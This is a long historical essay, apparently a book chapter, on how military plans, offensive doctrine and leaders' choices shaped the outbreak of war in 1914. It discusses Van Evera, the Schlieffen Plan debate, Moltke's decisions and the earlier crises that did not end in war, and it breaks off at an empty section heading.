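Van Evera collected what leaders said about delay, and most of them measured it in days or hours. Conrad thought every day was "of far-reaching importance". Moltke told Vienna on 30 July that every hour made matters worse. Krivoshein foresaw "certain catastrophe" if Russia held back. Bethmann feared that a late German mobilization would leave East and West Prussia, and perhaps Posen and Silesia, at Russia's mercy. Falkenhayn was calmer and thought Germany could start mobilizing two or three days after Russia and still finish first, though at other times he too wanted to move first. Van Evera infers from such remarks that leaders thought a lead of roughly one to three days was significant.

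A lead of that size is useful only if the rival doesn't notice it at once. In 1912 Russian officers were horrified to learn that Austria-Hungary had mobilized in Galicia without their knowledge. Sazonov believed that Germany could call up many reservists by personal notice, without a public announcement. He also hoped to keep Russia's own general mobilization quiet, but on the morning of 31 July the German ambassador stunned the Russian foreign ministry by arriving with one of the red posters that announced it.

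In practice, by Van Evera's reconstruction, rivals picked up signs of most major secret measures within about 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within one to two days. The first rumours of Russia's general mobilization reached Berlin late on the evening of the order, and reliable confirmation came at 11:45 the next morning. Germany ordered its own preliminary measures at one o'clock. The Germans seem to have taken longer, about two days, to notice France's early steps. Van Evera estimates that a state could gain at most two to four days by moving before a rival. This is about double the response time, because the state ends up a day or two ahead instead of a day or two behind.

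So the leaders weren't badly wrong about how long a lead they could get, but if Van Evera is right, they overestimated how much it mattered. In his account, the incentive to move first depends on how secretly a state can act, how far its lead changes the ratio of forces, and how much territory the new ratio allows it to take or hold. If any of these is zero, so is the incentive. Armies doubled or tripled in size when they mobilized, so a state that moved first could change the ratio of forces within days. But the cult of the offensive led people to overestimate how much territory would be won or lost as a result.

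Governments did not always put surprise first. Russia announced its partial mobilization openly, and France put off full mobilization until Germany had sent its ultimatums. But Russia and France tried to conceal their preliminary measures, Russia also tried to conceal its general mobilization, and Germany hid the plan for Liège. Van Evera concludes that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure", which seems about as strong a claim as his evidence supports. Much of that evidence comes from men who were arguing for mobilization at the time, and Joffre had good reason to make a day's delay sound dangerous. Keir Lieber, another political scientist, has since denied that German leaders expected a short war.

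### When a state that wants peace should strike

A small example shows how belief in the offensive could push a government that wanted peace into war. Two states in a crisis must each decide whether to strike or wait. Both prefer peace to any kind of war. The numbers show how much one of the states values each outcome.

| Outcome | Small advantage in moving first | Large advantage in moving first |
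|---|---|---|
| Neither strikes | 0 | 0 |
| Both strike at once | −50 | −50 |
| It strikes and the other waits | −40 | −20 |
| It waits and the other strikes | −60 | −80 |

Let *p* be the probability this state assigns to the other side striking. With the small advantage, striking is worth −50*p* − 40(1 − *p*), or −40 − 10*p*. Waiting is worth −60*p*, since the payoff is zero if the other side also waits. Striking is better when −40 − 10*p* is greater than −60*p*, or when *p* is above 0.8, so the state should wait unless it thinks an attack is very likely.

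With the large advantage, striking is worth −20 − 30*p* and waiting is worth −80*p*, so the threshold falls to 0.4. The state can now do better by striking even when it thinks the other side will probably stay at peace. In general, if striking first improves a state's outcome by *a* compared with a simultaneous war, and being struck first worsens it by the same amount, the threshold is 1 − *a*/50.

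Each side's fear also increases the other's. Suppose both states first put the risk at 0.3, and then a report that the neighbour has called its regiments back from manoeuvres raises one side's estimate to 0.45. That side does nothing if its threshold is 0.8, but prepares to strike if it is 0.4. The other side notices the preparations and, with good reason, raises its own estimate. Fast detection helps because a state that can respond within hours loses little by moving second. The values −20 and −80 then move back towards −50.

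A government acts on its estimates, even when they are wrong. Suppose the real advantage is small and the real chance of attack is 0.5. The average loss is then 45 from striking and 30 from waiting. A government that wrongly believes in the large advantage will calculate 35 for striking and 40 for waiting, and it will start a war that it should have avoided. Van Evera attributes this kind of error to 1914.

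Preventive war needs a different calculation. If a government expects its position to decay so badly that peace is worth −45, it should strike first for −40 even if it is certain that nobody plans to attack. Van Evera thinks German leaders probably ranked peace above a war against the whole Entente but below a war against France and Russia alone. If so, the threshold fits the fears of Russia and France better than it fits German policy before 29 July, when Berlin still hoped Britain would stay out.

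### Why armies preferred to attack

*The Ideology of the Offensive* (Snyder 1989, first published 1984) tries to explain why military professionals chose the offensive if the evidence favoured defence. It studies French, German and Russian planning and concludes that doctrine may follow the needs of armies as organizations more closely than it follows the weapons of the day. An attacker picks the time and place, so a staff can plan its moves in advance and hope to make the enemy react to them, whereas a defender has to prepare for several possible attacks and then improvise. Offensives also promise decisive victories, which bring an army prestige and money, and they give it grounds for keeping civilians out of the details.

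The French army had a further motive for favouring the offensive. Politicians on the left wanted to rely more on reservists, who could hold a fortified line after short training. Officers who insisted that only long-serving regulars could carry out an all-out attack were also defending the kind of army in which they had made their careers. They could have sincerely believed the doctrine even though it suited them. In Snyder's account, planners were also simplifying a task too complicated to analyse in full. Such biases can produce an offensive plan even when the government's only aim is self-defence.

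Scott Sagan (1986), in *1914 Revisited*, agreed that the offensive plans left diplomats little time and gave each side a reason to strike first once war seemed likely. But he thought the alliances required those plans. If either France or Russia had only defended its own frontier, Germany could have sent most of its army against the other. Each ally had to threaten an attack to pin German troops down, which is why the French had pressed for an early Russian offensive since the 1890s. In Sagan's view, a general with no professional bias might have written much the same plan.

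Van Evera's theory contains a possible reply, because he treats tight alliances as a product of the cult. An ally needs rescuing within weeks only if an attack can overwhelm it that quickly. The reply works fairly well for France, whose army could have met the Germans from prepared positions, but less well for Serbia, because Van Evera concedes that a Russia prepared only to defend its own soil would have left Austria-Hungary free to attack the Serbs. Serbia did throw back the invasion of August 1914, which suggests that even a small defender was stronger than its friends supposed. But Austria-Hungary was by then sending the Second Army to Galicia because of Russia, so the Serbian success doesn't show what would have happened without the alliance.

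Both explanations can be partly true. Alliance duties explain why both sides had offensive plans. Organizational bias may better explain why the plans required haste and why the staffs put so little effort into alternatives.

### Fewer wars when attack was easier

Van Evera's claim about 1914 belongs to a broader theory that offensive advantages make war more likely in any period. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) complains that scholars drew the theory largely from the First World War and then used the same war as their main test of it. He tests the theory over a longer period. Since nobody can add up the effects of every weapon, he treats long wars of attrition as evidence that defence was strong and short wars with decisive battles as evidence that attack was.

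By this measure defence dominated from 1648 to 1789. An invader who marched past a fortress exposed his supply lines, and a siege could use up most of a campaigning season. Napoleon's mass armies changed this, and better roads and railways later made such armies faster. If the theory were right, the nineteenth century would have been the more warlike period.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
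| Wars involving a great power, per year | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Wars between great powers, per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | under 10 months |
| Average great-power battle deaths in those wars | 152,070 | 38,620 |

War became rarer as attack became easier. Fearon suggests that rulers fear decisive wars because they can lose everything. In his example, a cautious ruler faces a war that can end only in total victory or total defeat, at even odds. He would accept a quarter of the disputed territory to avoid fighting. If a stalemate that leaves him with half is a third equally likely result, he will hold out for about 32 per cent, which leaves fewer bargains that both sides would accept. Rulers had reason to fear defeat, since Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Randolph Siverson and Gary Woller found that 44 per cent of regimes that started a war after 1815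 and lost it fell violently during the war or within three years.

Fearon also reports evidence that supports Van Evera. Distance favours the defender, and 59 of 67 wars between states since 1815 involved neighbours or countries less than 150 miles apart by water. Nuclear weapons, which make trying to conquer a nuclear state close to suicidal, have coincided with peace among the major powers.

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) tested the theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States, and judged that it explained a great deal. Supporters can cite this work against the charge that the theory rests on a single case. Fearon's objection to the definitions still stands. Van Evera counts defensive alliances and the diplomacy of powers like Britain as part of the balance between offence and defence, and Fearon objects that this comes close to saying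 that war is less likely when states act to prevent it.

The criticism weakens the general theory more than the account of July 1914. Fearon himself thinks faith in the offensive made leaders cautious for decades and then pushed them towards war once a crisis came. The worked example allows for both effects. If a simultaneous war means a loss of 100 instead of 50, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.7 for the same large advantage in moving first. Leaders who dread war more will tolerate more provocation before they strike, but a bigger advantage in striking first still makes them readier to do it.

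### Whether a stronger offensive always makes things worse

Other critics accept that easy conquest brings war and ask how much harm follows. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a paper by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe first posted in 2021, models two states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. A number *m* measures the attacker's advantage. When *m* is 3, a defender needs three times the attacker's arms for an even chance of winning, and when it is one third, the attacker needs three times the defender's.

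States do best in the model when defence is very strong, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. As the attacker's advantage, *m*, rises, peace requires more arms, until states can't afford enough to preserve it. Surprisingly, conditions improve when the advantage becomes overwhelming. Striking first then matters more than having a slightly larger army, so states spend less on arms. Their wars are also shorter. A war in the model is a series of operations, each with a probability of 1/(*m* + 1) of ending in stalemate and leading to another. It lasts eleven operations on average when defence has a ten-to-one advantage, two when neither side has one, and 1.1 when offence has a ten-to-one advantage. The winner then rules both territories and no longer needs an army to deter the loser. States do worst in between, where they arm heavily and still fight long wars.

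This is a limited objection to Van Evera. It concerns the harm that follows from offensive advantage, and Bressler and colleagues agree with him that such an advantage makes war more likely. They also measure welfare by the average prospects of states, and a good average does little for a state that is destroyed.

They also warn that leaders have often overestimated the offensive, and they list Austria-Hungary's invasion of Serbia among the wars that were meant to be quick but became years of attrition. The benefits in their model come from wars that are actually short. In 1914 the generals mistakenly believed that attack was easy, so Europe had the incentives to strike first that come with a strong offensive, but the war lasted more than four years.

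## How the German General Staff left its government one plan

By the summer of 1914 the German army had only one deployment plan. It began with an attack on France through Luxembourg and Belgium, even if the quarrel was with Russia over Serbia. Ten years earlier the General Staff had kept more than one plan up to date. It gave up the alternatives one at a time, usually for a sound military reason, and each time the government lost an option it might have wanted in a crisis.

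### A plan for a war with France alone

*The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014) explains that each German deployment plan lasted one year. Each November or December the chief of the General Staff issued secret directives, the railway division turned them into a timetable, and the new plan took effect on 1 April. Officers normally burned the old one. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief from 1891 to the end of 1905, kept an eastern deployment plan as an alternative to his western one. Under the eastern plan for 1901–02, the corps facing France would stay in their garrisons until the staff knew where the French were attacking.

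Schlieffen wrote his best-known memorandum, "War against France", around the end of 1905 as advice for his successor. The French were spending 193 million francs on modernizing their fortresses, and German guns could not break through the line along the border, so he proposed going around it. According to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), the army would march through the Netherlands and Belgium and destroy the French south-west of Paris about forty days after mobilizing. A war with France would therefore begin with the invasion of two neutral countries, including Belgium, which Britain had promised by treaty to protect.

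The memorandum left Russia out because Russia had just lost a war to Japan and gone through a revolution. In June 1905 Schlieffen had told the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, that the Russian army would probably get worse. Almost the whole German army could therefore go west. The Strategy Bridge summarizes the work of the historian Terence Holmes, who concludes that Schlieffen never meant this attack for a two-front war. For that war he preferred to let his enemies come to him and then counterattack.

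### The claim that there was no Schlieffen Plan

In 1999 Terence Zuber, a former US Army major, argued that there had never been a Schlieffen Plan. He thinks the memorandum was a plea for a larger army. It relied on some twenty-four divisions that Germany did not have, and Schlieffen's daughters kept it among the family papers. In Zuber's view, Schlieffen intended to meet a French attack with counterattacks near the frontier. His *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* blames the legend on retired officers, who from 1920 presented the memorandum as a nearly infallible plan that Moltke had failed to understand. That gave them an explanation for the German defeat on the Marne in September 1914.

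Ehlert and his co-editors collected several replies to Zuber. The English edition leaves out Zuber's own chapter because he refused permission, so his case appears there only through his critics. But the critics have good evidence that Zuber had not used, summaries of the deployment orders from 1893 to 1914 that survived in an East German archive. Under the orders for 1906–07, the last that Schlieffen prepared, every army except the Seventh was to wheel left through Belgium.

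Gerhard Gross, one of the editors, also used records of Schlieffen's last western staff ride, a 1905 exercise in which officers played out a campaign on maps. In one run the German side, which Schlieffen commanded, crossed the Seine near Rouen, well beyond Paris, on the thirty-fourth day of mobilization. Zuber had claimed that Schlieffen never practised such a march. Robert Foley points out in the same volume that most staff rides were for training and are poor evidence of real plans, but officers who took part in 1905 recalled that this one tested the new idea.

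The missing divisions are a weaker argument than they seem, because Schlieffen often planned with troops he did not have. In one 1904 exercise he assumed thirty-six reserve divisions. After some of his officers objected, he cut the number to twenty-three for the next exercise, still more than the twenty provided in that year's real plan for a war with France.

The idea of a Schlieffen Plan already existed during the war. In September 1914 the Bavarian representative at headquarters, Karl von Wenninger, wrote in his diary that Moltke and his staff "could only turn the handle and run Schlieffen's film" and were lost when the roll got stuck.

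Zuber's critics agree with him that retired officers invented the infallible version of the plan. Gross also accepts that the memorandum was guidance for a successor, not a finished operational plan, and finds Schlieffen much less dogmatic than his reputation suggests. Schlieffen adjusted his plans each year to what he expected the French to do. Moltke therefore did not simply inherit the single plan of 1914. By then he had been chief for eight years, and his own orders sent the army into Belgium.

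### What Moltke changed

| | Schlieffen's memorandum, 1905 | Moltke's orders, 1913–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected enemies | France, perhaps with Britain | France and Russia, perhaps with Britain |
| Corps for the attack on France through Belgium (Holmes's figures) | 48½ | 34 |
| The Netherlands | March through the south | Keep out, unless Liège resists too long |
| Liège | Go round it | Seize it at once |
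| Separate deployment against Russia | Available in the yearly plans | None |

Moltke left the Netherlands out of the invasion plan because he thought the war might be long. Britain would probably blockade Germany, he reasoned, and a neutral Netherlands with open ports could serve as a "windpipe" for imports. He also argued in 1911 that if Britain went to war over Belgian neutrality, it would have to respect Dutch neutrality too and could not land troops on the Dutch coast.

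This decision meant that the First and Second Armies, some 600,000 men with their horses and supplies, had to squeeze into Belgium through a gap only a few kilometres wide between Aachen and the Dutch border. Liège blocked the way and controlled the railways beyond. Moltke had no time for a siege, so he decided to take the city by surprise at the very beginning of the war. The staff had a plan for this by 1910.

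Schlieffen's plan might have given the government some days between ordering mobilization and sending troops across a border. Moltke's plan avoided invading the Netherlands, but it removed most of the time in which the invasion of Belgium could have been stopped. If diplomats had found a settlement on the third day of mobilization, German troops would already have been in Belgium.

In November 1913 he pressed Belgium's King Albert, who was visiting Potsdam, to let German troops through, but this only made the king more determined to resist. The orders for 1913–14 also contained a fallback, but it was to send the First Army across Dutch territory after all if Liège had not fallen by the twelfth day of mobilization.

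Moltke was willing to change the plan for military reasons. He thought the French might attack in Lorraine, and he placed eight corps on that side of the front. If the main French army came out of its fortresses there, he wrote, it would be pointless to keep marching through Belgium in strength, since the march was only a means of defeating that army. So he could imagine giving up the march once the fighting had started, but he had no version of the plan that would let a chancellor give it up beforehand to keep Britain out of the war.

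The General Staff dropped its last alternative in April 1913, when it stopped updating the eastern deployment. After that, Germany could not fight Russia without attacking France first. Moltke was sure that France and Russia would fight together. In the margin of Schlieffen's final memorandum, written in December 1912, he noted that both would mobilize at the same time. Their alliance made this a reasonable forecast, but the staff could have kept a timetable for a war it thought unlikely. In the orders for 1913–14, it even considered where in the west it might send the Eighth Army, which guarded East Prussia, if Russia stayed out, but it included no deployment for a war in which France stayed out.

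Georg von Waldersee, who said he had helped to create the deployment plan, admitted to another motive. He wrote in September 1914 that he had favoured a single plan to avoid "half measures", and that the staff had dropped the eastern deployment partly to prevent politicians from interfering at the last minute and spoiling the war in the west. If his account is right, the lack of an alternative was deliberate. One man's account does not prove that Moltke felt the same way, but Waldersee had little to gain by it, and he wrote it well before the post-war arguments about guilt gave officers a reason to shape their stories.

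### Who knew about Belgium and who knew about Liège

The chancellor knew more about the war plan than the story of its secrecy suggests. In December 1911 Moltke sent Bethmann and the war minister a memorandum explaining that Germany had to defeat France first. In December 1912, a year and a half before the crisis, he told Bethmann in writing that the attack would violate Belgian neutrality. If Van Evera is right that Bethmann heard about Liège only on 31 July, he did not know until then how soon the army had to move. He could reasonably have thought that mobilization would leave him time to exchange more telegrams.

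Bethmann was under pressure to mobilize before he knew this. In a letter of 29 July, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke (1914) warned him that the military situation was becoming less favourable by the day as Russia and France prepared. By then the army had only one plan for acting on that warning.

The Kaiser knew the general plan too. During the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, he wrote that Germany would have to take Paris before it could march against Moscow. Moltke told Conrad much the same in January 1909, though Germany and Austria-Hungary never agreed on a common operational plan.

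Earlier chancellors had also gone along with the army. 1914-1918-online finds that Germany's political leaders explicitly approved the operational planning and so voluntarily submitted to the army's authority. Gerhard Ritter, the historian who published Schlieffen's memorandum in 1956, held them mostly responsible for accepting such a plan without discussing its political consequences. They could refuse the army in other matters. Bismarck rejected the elder Moltke's proposals for preventive war in 1875 and 1887, and the chancellor's government, through the War Ministry, kept the army smaller than the General Staff wanted. But they treated the war plan as a matter for experts, and there is little sign that any of them asked for a second one.

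Secrecy made it harder for anyone else to question the plan. According to Gross, Moltke did not show Schlieffen's memorandum to the war minister, although the War Ministry decided how many divisions the army had and the memorandum required more than existed. Hamilton and Herwig describe a wider form of this problem in *War Planning 1914*, where the need to keep plans from the enemy limited how far governments could coordinate them.

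In Germany only Emperor Wilhelm II had authority over the chancellor, the General Staff, the War Ministry and the navy. No committee brought them together, and according to 1914-1918-online, Wilhelm was overwhelmed by the task of coordinating them. The army's plan was likely to bring Britain into the war, but the army and navy had made no plans to work together if that happened.

The navy also had only one plan. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz expected the British fleet to blockade the German coast closely, where he could fight it near Heligoland. In 1912 the British started planning a distant blockade from the Channel and the waters off Scotland. In a 1913 war game, the German naval staff tested an attack in British waters, and the German fleet was wiped out. Tirpitz's plan no longer matched British plans, but nobody replaced it.

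### The evening of 1 August

Wilhelm signed the mobilization order at about five in the afternoon. Soon afterwards he and his ministers read a telegram from Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London. Lichnowsky reported that Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, had suggested that Britain might stay neutral and keep France neutral as well if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm was delighted. He thought Germany could now fight only Russia, and he told Moltke to send the whole army east.

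Moltke had already left the palace with the signed order and had to turn back. He answered that it could not be done. The blog Chicago Boyz (2018) reproduces the popular historian Barbara Tuchman's account, in which 11,000 trains were due to run at ten-minute intervals and Moltke imagined soldiers separated from their supplies. He said that the arrangements had taken a year and that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions. "Your uncle would have given me a different answer", Wilhelm replied, meaning the elder Moltke, who had won the war of 1870.

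Wilhelm eventually gave way on the main point and agreed that the army would deploy in the west as planned, after which large forces could go east. But over Moltke's objections, he had an aide stop a division at Trier that was about to enter Luxembourg to secure its railways. Moltke went back to his office in despair and refused to sign the written order. At about eleven that night Wilhelm sent for him again. King George V had replied that there must have been a misunderstanding about Grey's suggestion. Wilhelm told Moltke he could now do as he liked, and the invasion of Luxembourg went ahead.

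Telegrams sent that evening confirm much of this. In a message quoted by the history website Weapons and Warfare, Wilhelm told King George that "technical reasons" prevented him from countermanding the mobilization, but that he would use his troops elsewhere if Britain guaranteed French neutrality with its fleet and army. Jagow, the foreign secretary, asked his ambassador in Paris to "please keep France quiet for the time being", although France had ordered its own mobilization that afternoon.

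The conversation itself is less certain. Moltke wrote the best-known account in November 1914, after losing his command, and his widow published it in 1922. Mombauer calls her edition thoroughly unreliable in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, because she chose what to include and altered some of the text. The remark about his uncle is probably genuine, because it is unflattering to Moltke. The phrase "technical reasons" in the telegram also shows that the argument about trains dates from that evening, so Moltke did not invent it later to excuse himself.

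He also had a political reason. In the same memoirs, he recalled telling the Foreign Office years earlier that he had very little faith in France staying neutral. If France entered the war while the German army was on its way to Russia, western Germany would be badly exposed. His refusal therefore depended partly on a political forecast, like the Russian officers' case against partial mobilization, and Wilhelm was free to challenge that forecast.

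Hermann von Staab, a general from the staff's railway department, learned only after the war what Moltke had said about the trains. According to HistoryNet, he was outraged at the insult to his department and published a book in 1925, with tables and charts, to argue that he could have moved a million men, in four armies, to the east in ten days. Popular accounts put Staab in charge of the railways in August 1914, but Wilhelm Groener held that post.

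Staab's claim is plausible up to a point. Mobilization did not begin until the next day, so hardly any of the 11,000 trains had started. He also proposed moving only four armies, leaving three to face France, which was safer than sending everything east as Wilhelm wanted.

But the staff would also have had to supply a million men in the east and decide what they were to do there. It had stopped preparing for an eastern deployment in April 1913, sixteen months earlier, and officers may well have burned the last plan. Staab had years to work out his tables, while Moltke had to answer that evening. A staff that had prepared for the switch could probably have made it.

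### Whether the routine caused the war

*Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1986) examines the role of armies' standing procedures in the outbreak of wars. To blame the German plan for the war, a historian has to show that the leaders wanted to do something else, that the plan stopped them, and that overruling the staff would have changed the result.

On 1 August Wilhelm plainly wanted to send the army east instead, at least for a few hours. The plan was part of what stopped him, since it included no eastern deployment he could order. He could still give orders, though, and the troops at Trier obeyed one that Moltke hated. Wilhelm gave up on going east partly because no office outside the General Staff could check what Moltke told him. The rigidity was therefore at least as much in how the government was organized as in the railway arrangements.

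The argument is weakest on the outcome, because the plan probably made little difference that night. Germany declared war on Russia that same evening, so a march to the east would not have kept the peace. It might have kept France, Belgium and Britain out, but only if Grey's suggestion had been a firm offer, and it came to nothing within hours.

The plan had already done more damage before then. Once the General Staff had dropped its eastern deployment plan, any German war with Russia had to include an attack on France, and the march through Belgium made British intervention much more likely. Mombauer judges that the lack of alternative plans significantly reduced Germany's political and military options at the end of July. The plan therefore explains how far the war spread better than it explains why the war began.

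Goertz and Levy, in a later discussion of how to explain single events, suggest that when several causes were all necessary, the rarest deserves the most weight. If a house with a gas leak explodes when a smoker lights a match, people blame the leak, because he has lit thousands of matches before. On an oil rig, where gas is often present, they blame the match. Every continental power had a mobilization timetable, and Europe had come through several crises with those timetables in place. A mobilization that required an attack on a neutral city within days was much rarer. By this rule, the decision to seize Liège matters more than the railway timetables.

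But a rare cause may itself have had another cause. Goertz and Levy report Levy's later view that the leaders of 1914 had choices but very little room to manoeuvre, and that Russia's growing strength gave Germany a reason to fight sooner. Fear of that growing strength had also helped to produce the plan. If that fear would have led to war under any plan, Moltke's staff work mainly determined where the war began and how many countries it drew in.

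## Whether plans or choices decided the outcome in 1914

A leader is locked in only if he would have acted differently had he been free to. Several historians doubt that this was true of many leaders in 1914. They accept that the timetables were tight and the German plan was reckless, but they think the men in charge understood this and went ahead anyway.

### What leaders thought general mobilization meant

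The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* that governments knew general mobilization meant war. He rejects the view that the war was an accident, in which governments ordered mobilization as a warning and then found that they could not take it back. In 1892 the French general Raoul de Boisdeffre told Tsar Alexander III that to mobilize was to declare war, and the Tsar agreed. On 29 July 1914 the German ambassador warned Sazonov, Russia's foreign minister, that further Russian measures would force Germany to mobilize, and that a European war would then be hard to prevent. Sazonov pressed for general mobilization the next day because, in Trachtenberg's view, he had concluded that war was coming and wanted Russia to be ready.

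Russia's secrecy supports Trachtenberg's view. A government that mobilizes to send a signal wants its rival to see it, but Russia announced only its partial mobilization, not the general one. In a later essay, which Jervis and colleagues summarize, Trachtenberg takes such duplicity in St Petersburg and Paris as a sign that both governments knew the risk they were taking.

Sazonov could have expected a German mobilization to be very dangerous without realizing that it included an attack on Liège within days. Even Bethmann seems to have learned this late. Luigi Albertini, an Italian newspaper editor who wrote the most thorough of the early studies, criticized Sazonov for misunderstanding how mobilization worked. According to 1914-1918-online, Albertini put the "final, definite responsibility" on the German planners, whose mobilization made war certain.

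Trachtenberg also finds talk of preventive war in France and Russia, not only in Germany, and he warns that refusing to compromise doesn't prove a government wants war. Britain, for example, refused to bargain over Poland in the autumn of 1939, and two years later Germany was trying to avoid war with the United States. The political scientist Dale Copeland replies that the governments in 1914 wanted different things. He thinks Germany preferred a war against France and Russia even to a local war in which Austria-Hungary punished Serbia, while France and Russia preferred peace and mobilized because they thought war was only days away.

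If Copeland is right, Germany was not locked in, because it got the war it wanted. Russia and France would have chosen peace, but they were under strategic pressure to mobilize because they expected Germany to gain from any delay. Trachtenberg's evidence counts heavily against the idea that leaders went to war by accident because they didn't understand their own war plans. But a government can understand exactly what mobilization means and still feel unable to wait.

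### A few men in each capital

Herwig asks who had the legal power to start a war and who actually made the decision. The Russian constitution gave the decision to the Tsar alone. The German constitution required the consent of the Bundesrat, which represented the federal states. In France both chambers of parliament had to agree, but the government argued that no formal vote was needed because the country had been attacked. Whatever the law required, a few men decided in each capital. Herwig thinks they weighed their options and chose war to protect their country's power and prestige.

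He has good evidence that generals could not force a war on their own. Conrad had asked for one for years, and his government kept turning him down. Italy is an even clearer case. Its chief of staff, Alberto Pollio, offered Austria-Hungary troops for a war against Russia and Serbia as late as April 1914, although nobody had told him what the alliance treaty required. In July the foreign minister, Antonio di San Giuliano, kept Italy out of the war. He and his colleagues judged that Austria-Hungary had provoked it, so the treaty did not apply.

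Herwig also points out that both Nicholas and Wilhelm said no to war during the crisis before their advisers persuaded them otherwise. So they could refuse, but much depended on what their advisers told them. Nicholas's advisers argued, among other things, that a partial mobilization would wreck a full one.

It is less clear how carefully anyone weighed the options. Herwig himself describes the German leaders as beset by doubts and incompetence, and he finds that no capital discussed what a war would cost or how to move to a war economy. A week before the assassination in Sarajevo, the Hamburg banker Max Warburg told Wilhelm that Germany grew stronger with every year of peace and should wait. But in the crisis, according to Hamilton and Herwig, German leaders saw a chance, which one of them called "now or never", both to protect Austria-Hungary and to remove the threat from the Entente.

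So the generals did not drag unwilling governments into war, but ministers could choose only among the courses their staffs had prepared. Bethmann could decide whether Germany would mobilize, but by then mobilizing meant invading Belgium. Herwig also concedes that any general staff that relaxed its schedule would have put itself at a disadvantage, the same strategic pressure Joffre described to his government.

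### Whether Germany went in with its eyes open

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, goes further than Herwig. He argues that German leaders provoked the war "with eyes wide open" to dominate Europe, knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. He denies that a plan for quick victory misled them, that they misunderstood modern warfare, or that they attacked for fear of being attacked first. Schools History's summary of his article, *Lieber (2007) on new Primary Source materials*, lists the cult of the offensive among the explanations he rejects. If he is right, Van Evera's theory loses its most important example.

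Some of Lieber's claims are better supported than others. Moltke did prepare for a long war, since he kept the Netherlands out of the invasion partly to have a route for imports. This is hard to reconcile with a general belief in a short war, though Bethmann's phrase "brief storm" suggests that the chancellor was more hopeful than the soldiers. The claim that Germany had no bold plan for a quick victory in the west is weaker, because the surviving deployment orders show a march through Belgium in great strength, whatever the staff privately thought of its chances.

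The record is mixed on how much governments feared being attacked first. According to 1914-1918-online, in the final days governments cared more about looking like the victim than about the military advantage of a sudden strike. Russia's general mobilization helped German leaders present the war to socialists and trade unionists as a defence against the Tsar. A government that thought an hour's delay might be fatal would have been unlikely to wait for its enemy to move first in order to win public support. But Germany planned to seize Liège by surprise, so it could not wait long after mobilizing.

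Jack Snyder answered Lieber in an exchange of letters, *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008). The exchange concerned defensive realism, the theory that states mainly want security and often fight because each one's efforts to be safe frighten the others. Many of the theory's ideas came from 1914. Snyder's earlier work on the offensive contains an answer to part of Lieber's case, because it does not require German planners to have been confident. Snyder argued that officers who could see only one way to win came to believe that it might work. A staff that dreads a long war has a reason to gamble on a quick one, so evidence of dread doesn't show that the belief in attack was unimportant.

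The dispute over motives is harder to settle. A Germany that dominated Europe would no longer have had to fear Russia, so the same documents can look like evidence of ambition or of fear. The historian Stephen Schuker, in the forum that Jervis introduced, objects that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Jervis thinks the fear was not unreasonable. Rising Russian power would have worried a cautious government too, but such a government might have tried diplomacy before risking a general war.

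### The crises that did not end in war

Europe had mobilization timetables, alliances and a faith in attack for years before 1914. In *First World War*, Mulligan asks why such a supposedly militarized system did not produce a general war much earlier. Europe's great powers did not fight one another between 1871 and 1914, although they came close several times.

| Crisis | Dispute | Outcome | German deployment plans |
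|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | French influence in Morocco | A conference at Algeciras largely favoured France | More than one |
| 1908–09 | Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia | Russia gave way under German pressure | More than one |
| 1911 | French control of Morocco | Germany accepted it in return for land in central Africa | More than one |
| Winter 1912–13 | Serbia's demand for a port on the Adriatic | Serbia gave way, and ambassadors met in London | More than one |
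| October 1913 | Serbian troops in Albania | Serbia withdrew after an ultimatum from Vienna | One |
| July 1914 | The murder of Franz Ferdinand | General war | One |

The crisis of 1905 suggests that military opportunity was not enough to cause a war. Russia had just lost to Japan, and Germany had its best chance in decades to fight France alone, but it went to a conference instead. The winter of 1912–13 is hard to reconcile with the argument that mobilization timetables forced governments into war. Russia kept back conscripts who were due to go home, and Austria-Hungary reinforced its troops in Galicia. The two armies faced each other for months before the governments agreed in March 1913 to reduce them again.

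Levy and Mulligan compare these episodes in *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021). They argue that slow-changing conditions, such as the structure of the alliances or the culture of Europe's elites, cannot explain why the 1914 crisis led to a great-power war when earlier ones did not. They attribute the difference to the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, which had shifted the regional balance of power and the alignments of the smaller states. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory. Romania, a secret ally of Austria-Hungary, was distancing itself from the alliance. Russia had lost much of its influence in Bulgaria and had more reason to stand by Serbia. Each side therefore had more to lose by giving way in 1914 than in 1909 or 1912.

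German policy had also changed. Germany discouraged Austria-Hungary from attacking Serbia in the winter of 1912–13 but promised it full support in July 1914. Franz Ferdinand, who had argued against a war with Serbia, had been assassinated.

Europe survived the four crises that Levy and Mulligan list before July 1914. This is a serious problem for the claim that the plans made war inevitable, but a smaller one for the claim that they made it more likely. If timetables and offensive doctrine had given each crisis a 90 per cent chance of ending in war, Europe would have had one chance in ten thousand of surviving all four. If the chance of war in each crisis was 20 per cent, Europe would have survived all four about 41 per cent of the time. The long peace therefore rules out the 90 per cent figure but is compatible with 20 per cent.

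The plans also changed between crises. July 1914 was the first major crisis in which Russia was about to order general mobilization and Germany had only one way to respond. The Albanian crisis of October 1913 shows that a single German plan did not turn every quarrel into a war, but Serbia backed down before Russia had to decide whether to mobilize, so Germany never used the plan. No great power ordered general mobilization in any of the earlier crises, so they don't show what would have happened after such an order.

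### How the room for choice shrank

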